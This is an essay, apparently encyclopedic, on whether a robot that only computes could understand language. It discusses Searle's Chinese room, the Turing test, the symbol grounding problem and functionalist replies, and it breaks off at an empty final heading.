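# Could a robot that only computes, without instinct or social life, understand anything?

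## The robot that only computes, and the question it raises

The robot that only computes is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. The robot answers questions, solves problems and holds a conversation as well as a competent adult, and it does all of this by applying formal rules to symbols and numbers. It has no hunger, fear or pain, so nothing that happens matters to it. Nobody raised it, so no parent named things for it and no other child laughed at its mistakes. The question is whether such a robot understands what it says and does.

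The word "hot" is a useful test case. If someone asks the robot about a pan that has just come off the stove, it answers that the handle will be hot and recommends a cloth. It can also explain that a "hot" curry may be spicy but cold, and that a "hot" temper has nothing to do with temperature. But the robot has never burnt itself, and nobody has ever shouted "hot" to warn it. Some people will say that anything that always uses the word correctly understands it. Others will say that the robot produces correct sentences about heat without understanding anything.

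Philosophers use cases like this one to argue against strong AI, the claim that a computer understands, and has a mind, simply because it runs the right program. The robot combines features of several published cases. The best known is from the American philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word of Chinese. The "aesthetic robot" in Friedland's *Wittgenstein and the Aesthetic Robot's Handicap* (2005) is more similar, because it handles language only by its conventional patterns. Friedland thinks it might work out from grammar and word counts who wrote an anonymous text, but could not reliably tell a meaningful text from a polished and meaningless one, because it lacks an affective life. Another case is the "robotic-mom" in Rakover's *Is a Conscious Robot a Scientific Hypothesis or Just a Faith?* (2023), though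 that case is about consciousness.

The robot described here is more capable than Friedland's. It gives the right answer about the meaningless text too. This is deliberate, because if the robot made silly mistakes, everybody could agree that it did not understand, but they would not learn whether computation was to blame.

### The terms of the question

Understanding here means grasping what words, signs or situations mean, not just producing the right response. A tourist who gets a coffee by reading a French sentence aloud from a phrasebook has produced the right response without knowing what the words mean.

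This definition leaves open whether understanding has to be conscious. Searle came to link the two closely, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that a program might produce understanding without consciousness, and that an advanced robot might have the consciousness and desires of a dog without understanding language. The difference also matters morally. In a 2011 exchange at Consciousness Online, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that feelings matter for being a proper subject of moral concern, and that using words meaningfully is a separate matter.

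The definition rules out settling the question by assuming that grasping a meaning is just responding well enough, though anyone is free to argue for that view. Penco (2024), in *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence*, takes up the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's descriptions of thinking as "operating with signs" and of understanding a language as being master of a technique. Penco observes that if that is all there is to it, one can hardly deny that present chatbots think. He adds that their technique differs from the human one much as an aeroplane's way of flying differs from a bird's.

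A system is purely computational if it only applies rules to symbols or numbers according to their form. The standard model is the machine that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into squares, each with room for one symbol, and it scans one square at a time. Its current condition and the scanned symbol determine its next step, which can be to write or erase a symbol, move one square, or change condition. Turing showed that a single machine of this kind can do what all the others do. Today's digital computers are physical versions of that single machine, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* explains, and they can all compute the same things, though at different speeds. A person with a pencil can also do these computations. Turing wrote a chess program to be carried out by hand, and the person following it did not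 need to know that the strings of symbols were chess moves.

That person was working with syntax, the form of symbols and the rules for handling them. Semantics is what the symbols mean. A rule that turns "the pan is hot" into "the pan is not cold" is syntactic, because someone who has never heard the words "hot" or "cold" can apply it without error. The fact that "hot" means high temperature is semantic. A writer in Philosophy Now denies that computers have syntax in Searle's sense, which is following rules to manipulate symbols that are meaningless to them. The robot in the thought experiment is assumed to have syntax, so this objection applies more to real computers than to the imaginary one.

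Intentionality is the property of being about something. A desire for chocolate is about chocolate, and a thought about Harry Potter is about Harry Potter even though he doesn't exist. Aboutness also makes error possible. If you hold dry ice next to a thermostat's sensor, the thermostat will turn on the furnace even in a warm room, and people find it natural to say that it "takes" the room to be cold. We can ask whether the thermostat has made an error or people are only talking as if it had, and the robot raises the same question in a more complex form.

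Functionalism is the view that a state counts as mental because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. The usual comparison is with a doorstop, which can be a wedge, a brick or a heavy dictionary, provided it holds the door. On this view, any state that plays the role of pain is pain, so a creature without nerves could have it. The computational version of functionalism takes this role to be information processing.

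According to strong AI, a chess computer with the right program really understands chess. Weak AI is only the claim that programs are useful because they can simulate what minds do. A psychologist might use the same chess computer to test a theory of how players choose their moves, without supposing that it understands the game. Searle did not object to weak AI. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes strong AI from computationalism, the claim that all thought is computation. Strong AI requires only that some artificial computation be thought, so one could accept that the robot understands "hot" by computing and still hold that people understand it in some other way.

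### The Turing test

In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. In his original version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's place. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* states the now familiar version, in which a machine counts as intelligent if a person conversing freely with it by text cannot reliably tell it from a human. An interrogator might type "Why do people blow on their soup?" and get an answer that anyone could have written.

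Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He was too optimistic about the date. At the 2000 Loebner Prize competition, a contest based on his imitation game, interrogators identified the machine every time. By early 2024, the ChatGPT models appeared close to passing the test, according to *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024).

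The robot passes the Turing test by stipulation, but people disagree about how much a pass would prove. Turing proposed that passing is enough to count as intelligent, but he didn't make it a requirement, because a machine could be as clever as we are and still be bad at imitating us. Searle disputes that passing is enough, because the right answers may come from a process in which nobody and nothing understands the questions.

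One response is to ask for a harder test. Harnad held that the right test is robotic, so that the candidate has to deal with things as well as words, but he denied that even passing it would be understanding by definition. *Understanding Is a Process* proposes a series of tests to find failures along different dimensions of understanding. For "hot", these could separately cover the literal sense, the figurative senses, and what to do about a hot pan. Such tests would teach us a good deal about an actual machine, but they cannot settle the thought experiment, in which the robot does well on any test of conversation.

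### Three readings of "only computes"

The essay *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* states that machines like these "do not think; they compute." This contrast presupposes that computing excludes thinking, which proponents of strong AI deny. The word "only" is also ambiguous, so the claim that a robot only computes can mean at least three things.

"Only computes" can mean simply that the robot runs a program. This describes how the robot works, but much else may also be true of it. Searle distinguishes the question of whether the brain is a digital computer from the question of whether the mind is a computer program. He answers the second with a firm no, on the ground that programs are purely formal and minds have contents. If the brain did turn out to be a digital computer, human beings would run programs too, and they understand what "hot" means. So running a program does not by itself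 show that something fails to understand, and on this reading the case against the robot is weak.

"Only computes" can also mean that nothing about the robot counts except its program. Two machines with the same program must then get the same verdict, whatever their materials or history. Sepetyi (2017) moves to this reading when he sharpens "Can a robot think?" to ask whether executing a program is enough for thinking. The sceptic has a much stronger case on this reading. A program treats the number 200 the same way whether it came from a thermometer or a stock exchange, and it is hard to see how the program by itself could make the number be about heat. Functionalists have replies to this argument, so it isn't a proof, but it does at least bear on what strong AI claims.

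Searle worded his sceptical conclusions carefully. He concluded that no digital computer understands Chinese "solely on that basis", meaning by running the program, and that no computer "qua computer" has anything the man with the rulebook lacks. A reader can fully accept both conclusions and still think that some particular robot understands because of its materials, its senses or its past.

Or the phrase can mean that the robot is cut off from the world. Symbols go in and symbols come out, and the robot has encountered "hot" only alongside other words. Many people probably have this picture in mind when they feel sure that the robot understands nothing, but that feeling may come from the robot's isolation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* sets out the "robot reply" to Searle, which holds that the symbols lack meaning for the man in the room because no sensory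 or motor link connects them with the things they are supposed to represent. On this view, the symbols lack grounding, a connection between a symbol and what it stands for that does not depend on an outside interpreter. The philosopher Tim Crane, quoted in the New Statesman (2024), agrees that computation alone is not enough for understanding. But he says that if the room had legs, a nose, hands and ears, it would be "less obvious" that the system can't understand.

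Much of the robot example's persuasiveness comes from shifting between these readings. Someone starts from the uncontroversial point that the robot runs a program, imagines it cut off from the world, and concludes that no program could ever be enough. But imagining the robot this way only supports a conclusion about isolation. To show that programs are insufficient, one has to hold everything else fixed and argue about the program itself.

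### Five robots and four positions

One way to keep these matters apart is to change the robot a feature at a time.

- The bare robot is the original case: a program with input and output, no drives and no upbringing. (Calling it a robot is generous, since a keyboard and a screen would do.)
- The robot with a body is the bare robot with sensors and limbs added. It can measure the temperature of the pan and lift it off the stove.
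- The robot with drives has a body, plus built-in needs and reactions that work as instinct does. It pulls its hand away from the pan before any question comes up.
- The robot raised among people has drives too, and people have taught and corrected it over years. Somebody once called out "hot!" as it reached for the pan.
- The copied robot is an exact duplicate of the robot raised among people, made in a factory and never taught.

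Giving the robot drives settles how it reacts but not whether it feels anything. Harnad said that he would design any robot of his to defend itself against being taken apart, but that it still could not be afraid if it had no feelings. The example of the copied robot separates a machine's past from its present state. Diane Proudfoot's *Robots and Rule-following* (2004) contrasts Turing, who was concerned only with behaviour, with Wittgenstein, who held that no machine could be intelligent without the appropriate history. The raised robot and its copy behave identically, so anyone who judges by behaviour has to treat them alike, while someone who gives weight to history can treat them differently.

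There are four main positions on these cases. Searle argues that no program is enough for understanding, and Bishop, in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), describes his argument as fatal, if correct, to the claim that machines can understand anything "qua computation". Defenders of strong AI hold that the right computation is enough, whatever it runs on. Others hold that understanding needs instinct or a living body, so that nothing can grasp "hot" unless heat can harm or benefit it; Friedland's complaint about the missing affective life suggests a similar view. A fourth group, drawing mostly on Wittgenstein, holds that understanding needs a shared social life, because words have their meaning in the practices of people who use them together. Penco cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus for the view that such a form of life cannot be programmed, and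 Otto Neumayer for the suggestion that robots might come to have a place in ours.

These positions differ on which robot, if any, would be the first to understand. A defender of strong AI can say that the bare robot understands, if its program is right. Those who require instinct will disagree at least until the robot has drives, and the stricter among them, who require a living body, may deny that any of the five understands. Those who require a social life will say no until the robot has had an upbringing, and they will disagree about the copy, which has everything the teaching left behind but was never taught. Searle's conclusion implies only that if one of these robots does understand, its program is not the whole reason.

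## Searle's case that no program is enough for understanding

Many people who imagine the bare robot feel sure that it understands nothing, and they take this to refute strong AI. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The bare robot runs a program and has nothing else that might matter: no drives, no upbringing and no contact with the things it talks about.
2. The bare robot does not understand what it says.
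3. Therefore no program is enough for understanding.

The conclusion does not follow, because strong AI implies only that the right program produces understanding. If the bare robot understands nothing, a defender of strong AI can say that it has the wrong program. Two programs can give the same answers by different steps. A better one might contain something that functions like hunger or fear, or might build up its knowledge by learning from people.

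The example also doesn't show what the robot is missing, because the robot differs from a person in several ways. If a plant dies after a month without water or light, the gardener can't tell which lack killed it. Similarly, someone who thinks understanding needs instinct can blame the robot's lack of drives, while someone who thinks it needs social life can blame the lack of an upbringing, and the example doesn't favor either view.

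To reach strong AI, the argument needs a further premise:

1. The bare robot does not understand what it says.
2. So it lacks something that understanding requires.
3. No program could supply what it lacks.
4. Therefore no program is enough for understanding.

This version is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the claim that no program could supply what is missing, and imagining one robot gives no reason to believe that claim. Strong AI is the claim that there is at least one program such that anything running it understands. To refute it, a critic has to show that, for every program, something could run it without understanding, as Searle tried to do.

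### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) begins with programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it held information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI claimed that the machine understood the story and that its program explained how people understand stories.

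Searle tests these claims by imagining that he does the computer's job himself. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to send back. The rules identify symbols only by shape, so he can follow them perfectly without knowing what the symbols mean.

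The people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call the symbols he sends back "answers" and the English rules "the program". He knows none of this. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's.

Searle then supposes that the same people also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those too. To someone outside reading the answers, the Chinese and English ones are equally good. But he knows that the English story is about a hamburger, whereas with the Chinese story he knows only which shape to write after which. Since his answers are equally good in both languages, their quality can't be what makes the difference between understanding and not understanding.

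The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the argument in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

This argument has the form that the robot argument lacked, because "that program" can be any program a defender of strong AI names. Searle says his point does not depend on the details of Schank's software, since a person could follow whatever formal rules the programmers chose and understand nothing.

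Harnad (2012), in *Minds, Brains and Turing*, explains why one man's experience can tell us something about computers. Computation is independent of what carries it out, so if running a program were enough to produce understanding, anything that ran the program would understand, including Searle. One clear case of running the program without understanding would therefore refute the claim.

It is less obvious that the failure is clear. Harnad imagines that Searle has been corresponding in Chinese for forty years, and that his pen friend asks, in Chinese, whether he understands the language. Following the rules, Searle sends back something like "What an absurd question!" If somebody asks him in English, he truthfully says that he doesn't understand a word. Harnad accepts the English answer, because he thinks that what is missing is the feeling of understanding, and only Searle can know whether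 he has that feeling. But this makes the argument depend on a link between understanding and consciousness. Someone who thinks that understanding can be unconscious has less reason to trust Searle's report. His report is also only about himself, and supporters of the "systems reply" say that the whole room understands even though he does not. (Searle's answer is that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and would still understand no Chinese.)

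Searle admits he has not shown that human understanding involves no program. He says only that nobody has given a good reason to think it does. So even if his argument succeeds, it shows that a program is not enough for understanding, but understanding could still require one.

Searle's room argument applies to neural networks as well as to older software with explicit rules about restaurants. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, Bishop, who denies that computation can produce understanding, describes how an artificial neuron works. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results to a fixed "bias", and fires if the total is zero or more. Given enough time, a person with a pencil could do these sums for every neuron in the network. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) treats Searle's criticism as covering both systems that manipulate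 symbols and "connectionist" systems, which are networks of simple units with adjustable links.

### Earlier machines that nobody inside understands

Before Searle, the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz also imagined looking inside a thinking machine and finding no thought there. In section 17 of the *Monadology*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, he describes a machine that supposedly thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged in proportion until a visitor can walk in as if into a mill. The visitor sees parts pushing one another but nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception must belong to a simple substance and not to a machine.

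Leibniz's example shows that you can watch all of a machine's parts without seeing how they could produce experience. It doesn't show that they can't, because a visitor to an enlarged brain would be just as puzzled. Leibniz's conclusion is also much broader than Searle's. It applies to every physical mechanism, while Searle thinks brains are machines that think.

Turing's hand-worked chess program, his "paper machine", is closer to the Chinese room because a person carries it out. If someone who had never heard of chess worked through the program in a closed room and passed out the moves on slips of paper, opponents outside might think that person played very well. This proves that whoever carries out a program need not understand what it is for, but it leaves open whether anything else does.

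In Dneprov's Soviet short story *The Game* (1961), Professor Zarubin asks 1,400 delegates at a congress of young mathematicians to sit in marked sections of a stadium. Each receives binary numbers from a neighbour, applies a simple rule and passes on the result. The narrator, for example, keeps the first four digits and drops the rest. The next day Zarubin explains that they have acted as the parts of a Ural, a Soviet computer, and have translated a sentence into Russian from Portuguese, a language none of them knows.

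Zarubin concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. A delegate called Golovin objects that the participants were acting like neurons, and nobody ever claimed that a single neuron has thoughts. Zarubin replies that the stadium air must then have been full of "machine superthoughts" that none of the participants knew about. Golovin gives up too easily. No neuron understands Portuguese either, so the participants' ignorance does not prove that the whole system failed to understand. Searle's version is better here because it has only one worker. We can ask him what he understands, and he can take over the entire process by memorising it, whereas nobody can answer for the whole stadium.

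### The argument from syntax

Searle also gives a general explanation of why the man in the room fails. A computer has "a syntax but no semantics". If you type in "2 plus 2 equals?", it will print "4", but it has no idea that "4" means four, or that it means anything. In 1984 he turned this explanation into a derivation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia reports:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
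2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantic content nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

Programs are formal almost by definition, and hardly anybody denies that people mean something by their words. The controversial premise is that syntax doesn't suffice for semantics, and Searle supports it with the Chinese room. So the derivation isn't independent of that thought experiment. If the man's failure to understand Chinese is poor evidence that nothing there understands it, the derivation loses its main support.

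Formal logic gives the premise some further support. A logician sets out symbols and rules for combining them before giving the symbols a meaning, and the rules do not determine that meaning. Critics reply that this holds for symbols on paper, but that a running computer is a physical system in which one event causes another. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observes that a program lying on a shelf can't even add. David Chalmers, another philosopher, parodies Searle's argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

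Searle's 1980 paper suggests an answer. A machine running a program has many other causal properties, but the same program could always run on a machine without them. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum showed how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. This weakens the comparison with baking, since a recipe calls for flour and an oven, while a program doesn't require any particular material. But the critics still have a point, because all the machines that run a program share a pattern of causes and effects that the program on the shelf lacks. Defenders of strong AI think the right pattern is enough for meaning, and the derivation gives them no reason to change their minds unless the Chinese room has already convinced them.

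In the 1990s Searle went further and argued that a thing computes only relative to an observer who interprets it as computing. He claimed that, on the right interpretation, the molecules in a wall are running WordStar, an early word processor. Chalmers and others reply that a real computer would have behaved differently if its input had been different. That seems right, because a computer running WordStar displays a different letter when someone presses a different key, while the wall has no such response. The Chinese room argument does not depend on Searle's stronger claim, because everyone agrees that the man in the room is following a program.

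### The causal powers of brains

Searle still says that machines can obviously think, because we are such machines. He also thinks that an artificial machine could think if it had a nervous system sufficiently like ours, since duplicating the causes would duplicate the effects. Quite different materials might also work. Whether Martians could have minds with brains made of different stuff is, for him, a scientific question, like whether photosynthesis could work with a chemical other than chlorophyll.

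Searle thinks brains produce intentionality the way other organs produce their effects, and he classes understanding with lactation and photosynthesis. A computer simulation of lactation produces no milk, and a simulation of a storm gets nobody wet, so he sees no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. Since brains produce understanding and programs alone don't, he infers that anything else that understands must have causal powers equal to the brain's.

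Searle calls this inference trivial, and it is. Whatever produces understanding must have the power to produce it, but this leaves open which features of the brain matter. He asserts that stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes are the wrong kind of stuff, but he has no theory from which this follows. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that the relevant power seems to lie in the brain's patterns of interconnection, which carry out the right information processing. If so, a machine made of another material could have it. The comparison with milk also assumes that understanding is a product, like milk, and not an activity like playing chess, where a simulation much less clearly falls short of the real thing. I think these gaps matter more for Searle's positive view than for the Chinese room, because we can know that a program is not enough without knowing what else is needed.

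### Adding a camera and limbs

According to the robot reply, the man in the room doesn't understand his symbols because nothing links them to the world. Its supporters would give the computer a body with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could walk around, hammer nails and learn what a hamburger is by seeing and making one.

Searle first answers that the robot reply gives up the original claim. If a program needs the right connections to the world to produce understanding, then the program alone is not enough. He is right, so the robot reply cannot save strong AI as he defined it, even if the reply is true.

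Searle also denies that the robot would understand, and he argues this by imagining the man inside it. Some of the Chinese symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out operate the motors, but nobody has told him this. When the robot's hand moves towards a hot pan, the man receives a string of symbols, looks it up and sends out another string that moves the hand away, all without knowing about the pan or the hand. Searle concludes that the camera has only given the man more symbols to work with.

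This shows that the man learns nothing from the extra symbols, but it may not show anything about the robot. The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed in 1980 that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs. But he thought a computer could have beliefs if it had the right causal connections to the world. He said a man sitting in the robot's head is the wrong connection, and Searle can't infer from this that every connection would fail.

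The Stanford Encyclopedia describes later theories that develop this thought, on which a state inside a system can represent kiwis, for example, if it has the right causal connection to the presence of kiwis, even if nothing inside the system knows about the connection. The man's ignorance would then not matter. Searle rejects such theories because he thinks meaning is subjective and connected with consciousness. So whether his answer succeeds depends on which theory of meaning is correct, and putting the man inside the robot does not settle that.

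### The symbol grounding problem

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, agrees with Searle about the room but holds that the right kind of system could supply the missing meaning. He asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Looking up one string of symbols leads only to another string to look up, without end. Learning Chinese this way as a second language would be very hard, though people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world. Learning it this way as a first language would be impossible, and a system that has only symbols is in that position. Harnad's symbol grounding problem is the question of how such a system's symbols could ever acquire meaning.

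The dictionary shows that definitions alone can't give every word its meaning, because at least some words have to connect with things in another way. Harnad thinks that making this connection takes much more than adding a camera, because the system would still have to pick out the things its symbols stand for from everything the camera takes in.

His own proposal adds two kinds of representation that are not symbols. Iconic representations are internal analogues of the patterns that things produce on the senses, such as the many shapes that horses cast on the retina. A system can use them to judge how similar two inputs are, but not to tell which inputs are horses, because the images of horses, mules and donkeys blend into one another. To tell which are horses, it needs categorical representations, which are learned or innate detectors for the features that reliably distinguish horses from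 anything it might confuse with them. The word "horse" then names the category that the detector picks out.

Once a system has some words of this kind, it can acquire others through descriptions. If it can already recognise pans and flat things, it can learn what a griddle is from "a griddle is a flat pan" before it has seen one. Harnad suggests that neural networks could learn the detectors, so his model would combine networks with symbols.

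*The Vector Grounding Problem* points out that this makes Harnad's problem narrower than Searle's. It concerns only symbolic AI, and Harnad is hopeful about solving it, though he still rejects the idea that thinking is only computation. In his 2012 essay he argues that sensing and moving are dynamic physical processes, so a system that depends on them does more than compute. If he is right, Searle's objection about the man inside the robot is also weaker. The man can take over the program by following rules, but he can't take over the detectors that way, and on Harnad's model the detectors are part of what gives the words their meaning.

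Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, presents a dilemma for anyone who thinks that the mind is a digital computer. If the computer's symbols have meaning from the start, computation does not explain where that meaning came from. If they start out meaningless, Müller argues, the system can never begin to ground them, because grounding requires processes that are already about something. This last step is questionable, because a detector could respond to horses, and a system could attach a symbol to its output, before anything in the system was about horses. But the dilemma still casts doubt on the idea that a program could ground its own symbols by computing alone. Harnad's model does not depend on that idea, since it has parts that don't compute.

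Harnad claims only that grounding is necessary. The robot in his 2012 essay can point to the things it talks about and deal with them as well as any person can, for a lifetime. Harnad still asks whether it means what it says. He thinks meaning something involves a feeling, and a complete causal explanation of what the robot can do would not rule out that it feels nothing. So on his view, the robot with a body has something the bare robot needs, but we can't be sure it has everything needed for understanding.

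### Programmed drives and a programmed upbringing

Searle's 1980 paper does not discuss robots with programmed drives or a programmed upbringing, but it is easy to infer what his argument implies about them. He comes closest when he responds to the idea that programmers would have special trouble giving a computer pain or love. He says these are neither harder nor easier than thinking. In his view, a computer needs only the right input and output and a program in between to simulate any of the three, but the simulation is not the real thing.

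We can give the man in the room a version of hunger. He follows a rule to add one to a certain number every hour and, when it reaches fifty, to send out a particular string of symbols. Unknown to him, the string sends the robot to its charger. He does not feel hungry when the number rises, and he doesn't know that it has anything to do with energy. He could also follow a rule that pulls the robot's hand away from a hot pan without learning anything about heat.

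An upbringing makes no difference either, as long as it reaches the man as symbols. Suppose people spend twenty years teaching the robot to speak and correcting its mistakes. Each correction arrives as another string of symbols, and the man follows the rulebook's instructions for revising its rules. After twenty years of revisions, he still can't tell which symbol means "hot". If the original argument is sound, neither drives nor an upbringing can give the robot understanding just by changing its program.

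Searle accepts that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide enough range, it would be rational and even irresistible to think it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing else about it. He thinks we would drop the idea once we learnt that a formal program produced the behaviour, and would then regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". He says we credit dogs and apes with minds partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and partly because their bodies are made of similar stuff to ours.

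In Searle's view, a robot could understand only because of something other than its program. He thinks he understands English because he is an organism with a certain biological structure. If engineers built a robot's drives from materials with the same causal powers as a brain, the robot might understand, but because of those materials, not its program. If such a robot were raised among people, an exact duplicate from a factory would have the same materials, so Searle's argument gives no reason to treat the two differently.

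Searle's argument does not depend on the robot's lack of instinct and social life. If we gave the robot both in the form of programs, the argument would be just as strong or as weak as before. Accepting the Chinese room argument therefore gives no reason to think that understanding requires instinct or social life.

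## The case that the right computation is enough

Functionalists can agree that the bare robot understands nothing because it has no drives or upbringing. But they think these matter only because they organise a creature's internal states. A child who fears burns notices steam, keeps her hands back and remembers which pan hurt her. When her father shouts "hot!", she connects the word with those reactions, and later she learns to use it for curries and tempers too. She now has a set of states that respond to certain things, affect one another and lead to action. A program can specify such a set of states, so a robot that lacks them may just have the wrong program.

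Functionalists can also answer the example of the man whose hourly count sends the robot to its charger. Hunger makes people notice bakeries, lose patience with lectures and eat things they would normally refuse. A number that triggers one errand plays very little of hunger's role, so functionalists can agree that it isn't hunger. They disagree with Searle about a program that reproduces the whole role.

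In *Robots*, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1964) imagines a community of robots that speak English and do science but know nothing about their insides. When one of them sees something red, an internal switch called flip-flop 72 turns on, and the robot may say that something looks red. It can do this without knowing that it has any flip-flops, much as the ancient Greeks could describe what they saw without knowing how nerves work. After some centuries, the robots discover flip-flop 72. Their philosophers disagree about whether seeing red simply is having that switch on, using the same arguments that human philosophers use about sensations and brain states.

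Putnam holds that nobody can define mental states one at a time by the behaviour they produce. Someone who knows the answer to a question will give it if she wants to and isn't confused, but we would have to define wanting to answer by what she would do if she knew the answer. So a psychological theory has to describe how mental states relate to one another, as well as to the senses and to behaviour. A robot's internal states could be related in the same ways. Robots with quite different parts could even share one psychology, and "I have the sensation of red" would then mean the same thing whichever of them said it.

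The philosopher Kurt Baier objected that a person reports a sensation because she knows she has it, while the flip-flop merely causes the robot to speak. Putnam replies that the robot can also have a state that plays the role of knowing, and that this state can help cause the report. He puts the robot's "knowing" in quotation marks because it may not be real knowing if the robot isn't conscious. Anyone who denies that the robots have minds therefore has to find a difference other than the roles their states play, though the comparison doesn't prove that they have minds.

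### Simulated fires and artificial hearts

Like Searle, Kary and Mahner object that a simulation isn't the real thing. In *How Would You Know if You Synthesized a Thinking Thing?* (2002), they point out that a computer model of a fire is not hot, and conclude that a computer model of a thinking thing does not think. They distinguish a thing's activities from its tasks. Burning fuel is an activity of a car engine, and driving the wheels is one of its tasks, which an electric motor can do without burning anything. Kary and Mahner class thinking as an activity of the brain, so on their view a machine that performed the brain's tasks by other means would not be thinking.

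They also claim that a functionalist who admits that the simulated fire is cold has committed "philosophical suicide". This seems wrong, because functionalism is a view about minds, not fires. A principle of Chalmers's, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the difference: a simulation of something is the real thing if being that thing depends only on how a system is organised. Being hot depends on more than that. Being a heart perhaps doesn't, since an artificial heart that pumps blood round a body seems to be a real heart. Neither side can assume without argument that thinking is like a fire or like a heart.

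Functionalists defend their answer by imagining a man called Otto, whose disease destroys his neurons one at a time. Surgeons replace each with an artificial neuron that responds to signals exactly as the old one did, so Otto behaves as before, talking sensibly and insisting that he understands. If understanding depends on biological material, he must lose it somewhere along the way. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who used a similar case against Searle in 1980, described someone who keeps speaking as before but no longer means anything by it. That is hard to believe, though not impossible. At most, the case shows that a copy of a brain's organisation would understand, and the bare robot's program need not resemble a brain.

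### The systems reply and the memorised rulebook

Most functionalists who answer the Chinese room argument agree that the man in the room does not understand Chinese. They say he is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the stored data and the paper he uses to keep track of his work, and that the whole system may understand even though he doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the philosopher Margaret Boden, who points out that we don't say a brain sees bean sprouts or understands English. People do these things, and their brains make it possible.

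The first of Searle's two answers is that the bits of paper clearly don't understand Chinese, and it is hard to see how adding them to a man who doesn't understand it either could make any difference. This is weak, because neither blade of a pair of scissors can snip alone, but the two together can.

Searle's second answer, that he could memorise everything, is better. He could then leave the room and chat with people in Chinese in the street. The whole system would be inside him, but he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. If he is the whole system and doesn't understand Chinese, then the system doesn't understand it.

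But a person can contain a system without knowing what that system knows. In the philosopher Jack Copeland's example, parts of a cricketer's brain solve tensor equations to catch a ball, though most cricketers couldn't tell you what a tensor is. Similarly, something inside Searle might understand Chinese without his noticing. The philosophers Cole and Block compare him to someone with two personalities, one that speaks only English and one that speaks only Chinese.

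Evgeny Loginov and five other philosophers add another example in *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* (July 2026). The chemicals that carry signals between a Chinese speaker's neurons stop working, and a tiny demon runs around her brain delivering the signals instead. She talks as before, and Searle would presumably say that she still understands Chinese. Nobody would ask the demon whether she does. Loginov and colleagues admit that a defender of Searle can point out that her Chinese is still connected with what she sees, does and remembers, whereas the man has memorised only rules for exchanging one string of symbols for another. But this difference is about contact with the world, so it supports the robot reply at least as much as it supports Searle.

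### The virtual mind reply

Searle's answer about memorising works only if the understanding has to belong to the person or machine that runs the program. Supporters of the virtual mind reply deny this, saying a running program can create a new mind, distinct from both that person or machine and the system as a whole. For example, a games console can run a clever character who speaks only Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, and it would make no sense to ask which of them the console is.

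Cole defends the reply by adding detail to the imagined conversation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains. People might ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will come from the program and its data, so they won't describe Searle, and they may express memories and opinions he doesn't share. The same program might also answer questions in Korean as somebody else, with a different past and no knowledge of Chinese. These two can't both be Searle, because they contradict each other. Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese is not evidence against it.

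Chalmers similarly thinks we might find two mental systems in the same physical space, with the operator only a "demon" who keeps the second one running. This is a better objection to the Chinese room than his parody about cakes because, as Loginov and colleagues point out, Searle's man does run the program.

The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a person carrying out a program could produce a disembodied understanding that makes no difference to their own consciousness. But Roger Sperry's experiments on people with "split brains", in whom surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves, suggest that one brain can perhaps support two centres of consciousness, so two minds in one head may not be so absurd.

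A more serious problem is that having personal details, such as a height and a breakfast, isn't enough to make someone real. Sherlock Holmes has an address and plays the violin, but Conan Doyle did not create another person who understood English by writing about him. So the virtual mind reply doesn't show that running the program would create a mind that understands Chinese. It does reveal a gap in Searle's argument, because he has shown only that he could run the program without understanding Chinese himself, not that nobody would understand it.

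### Why it seems obvious that nothing understands

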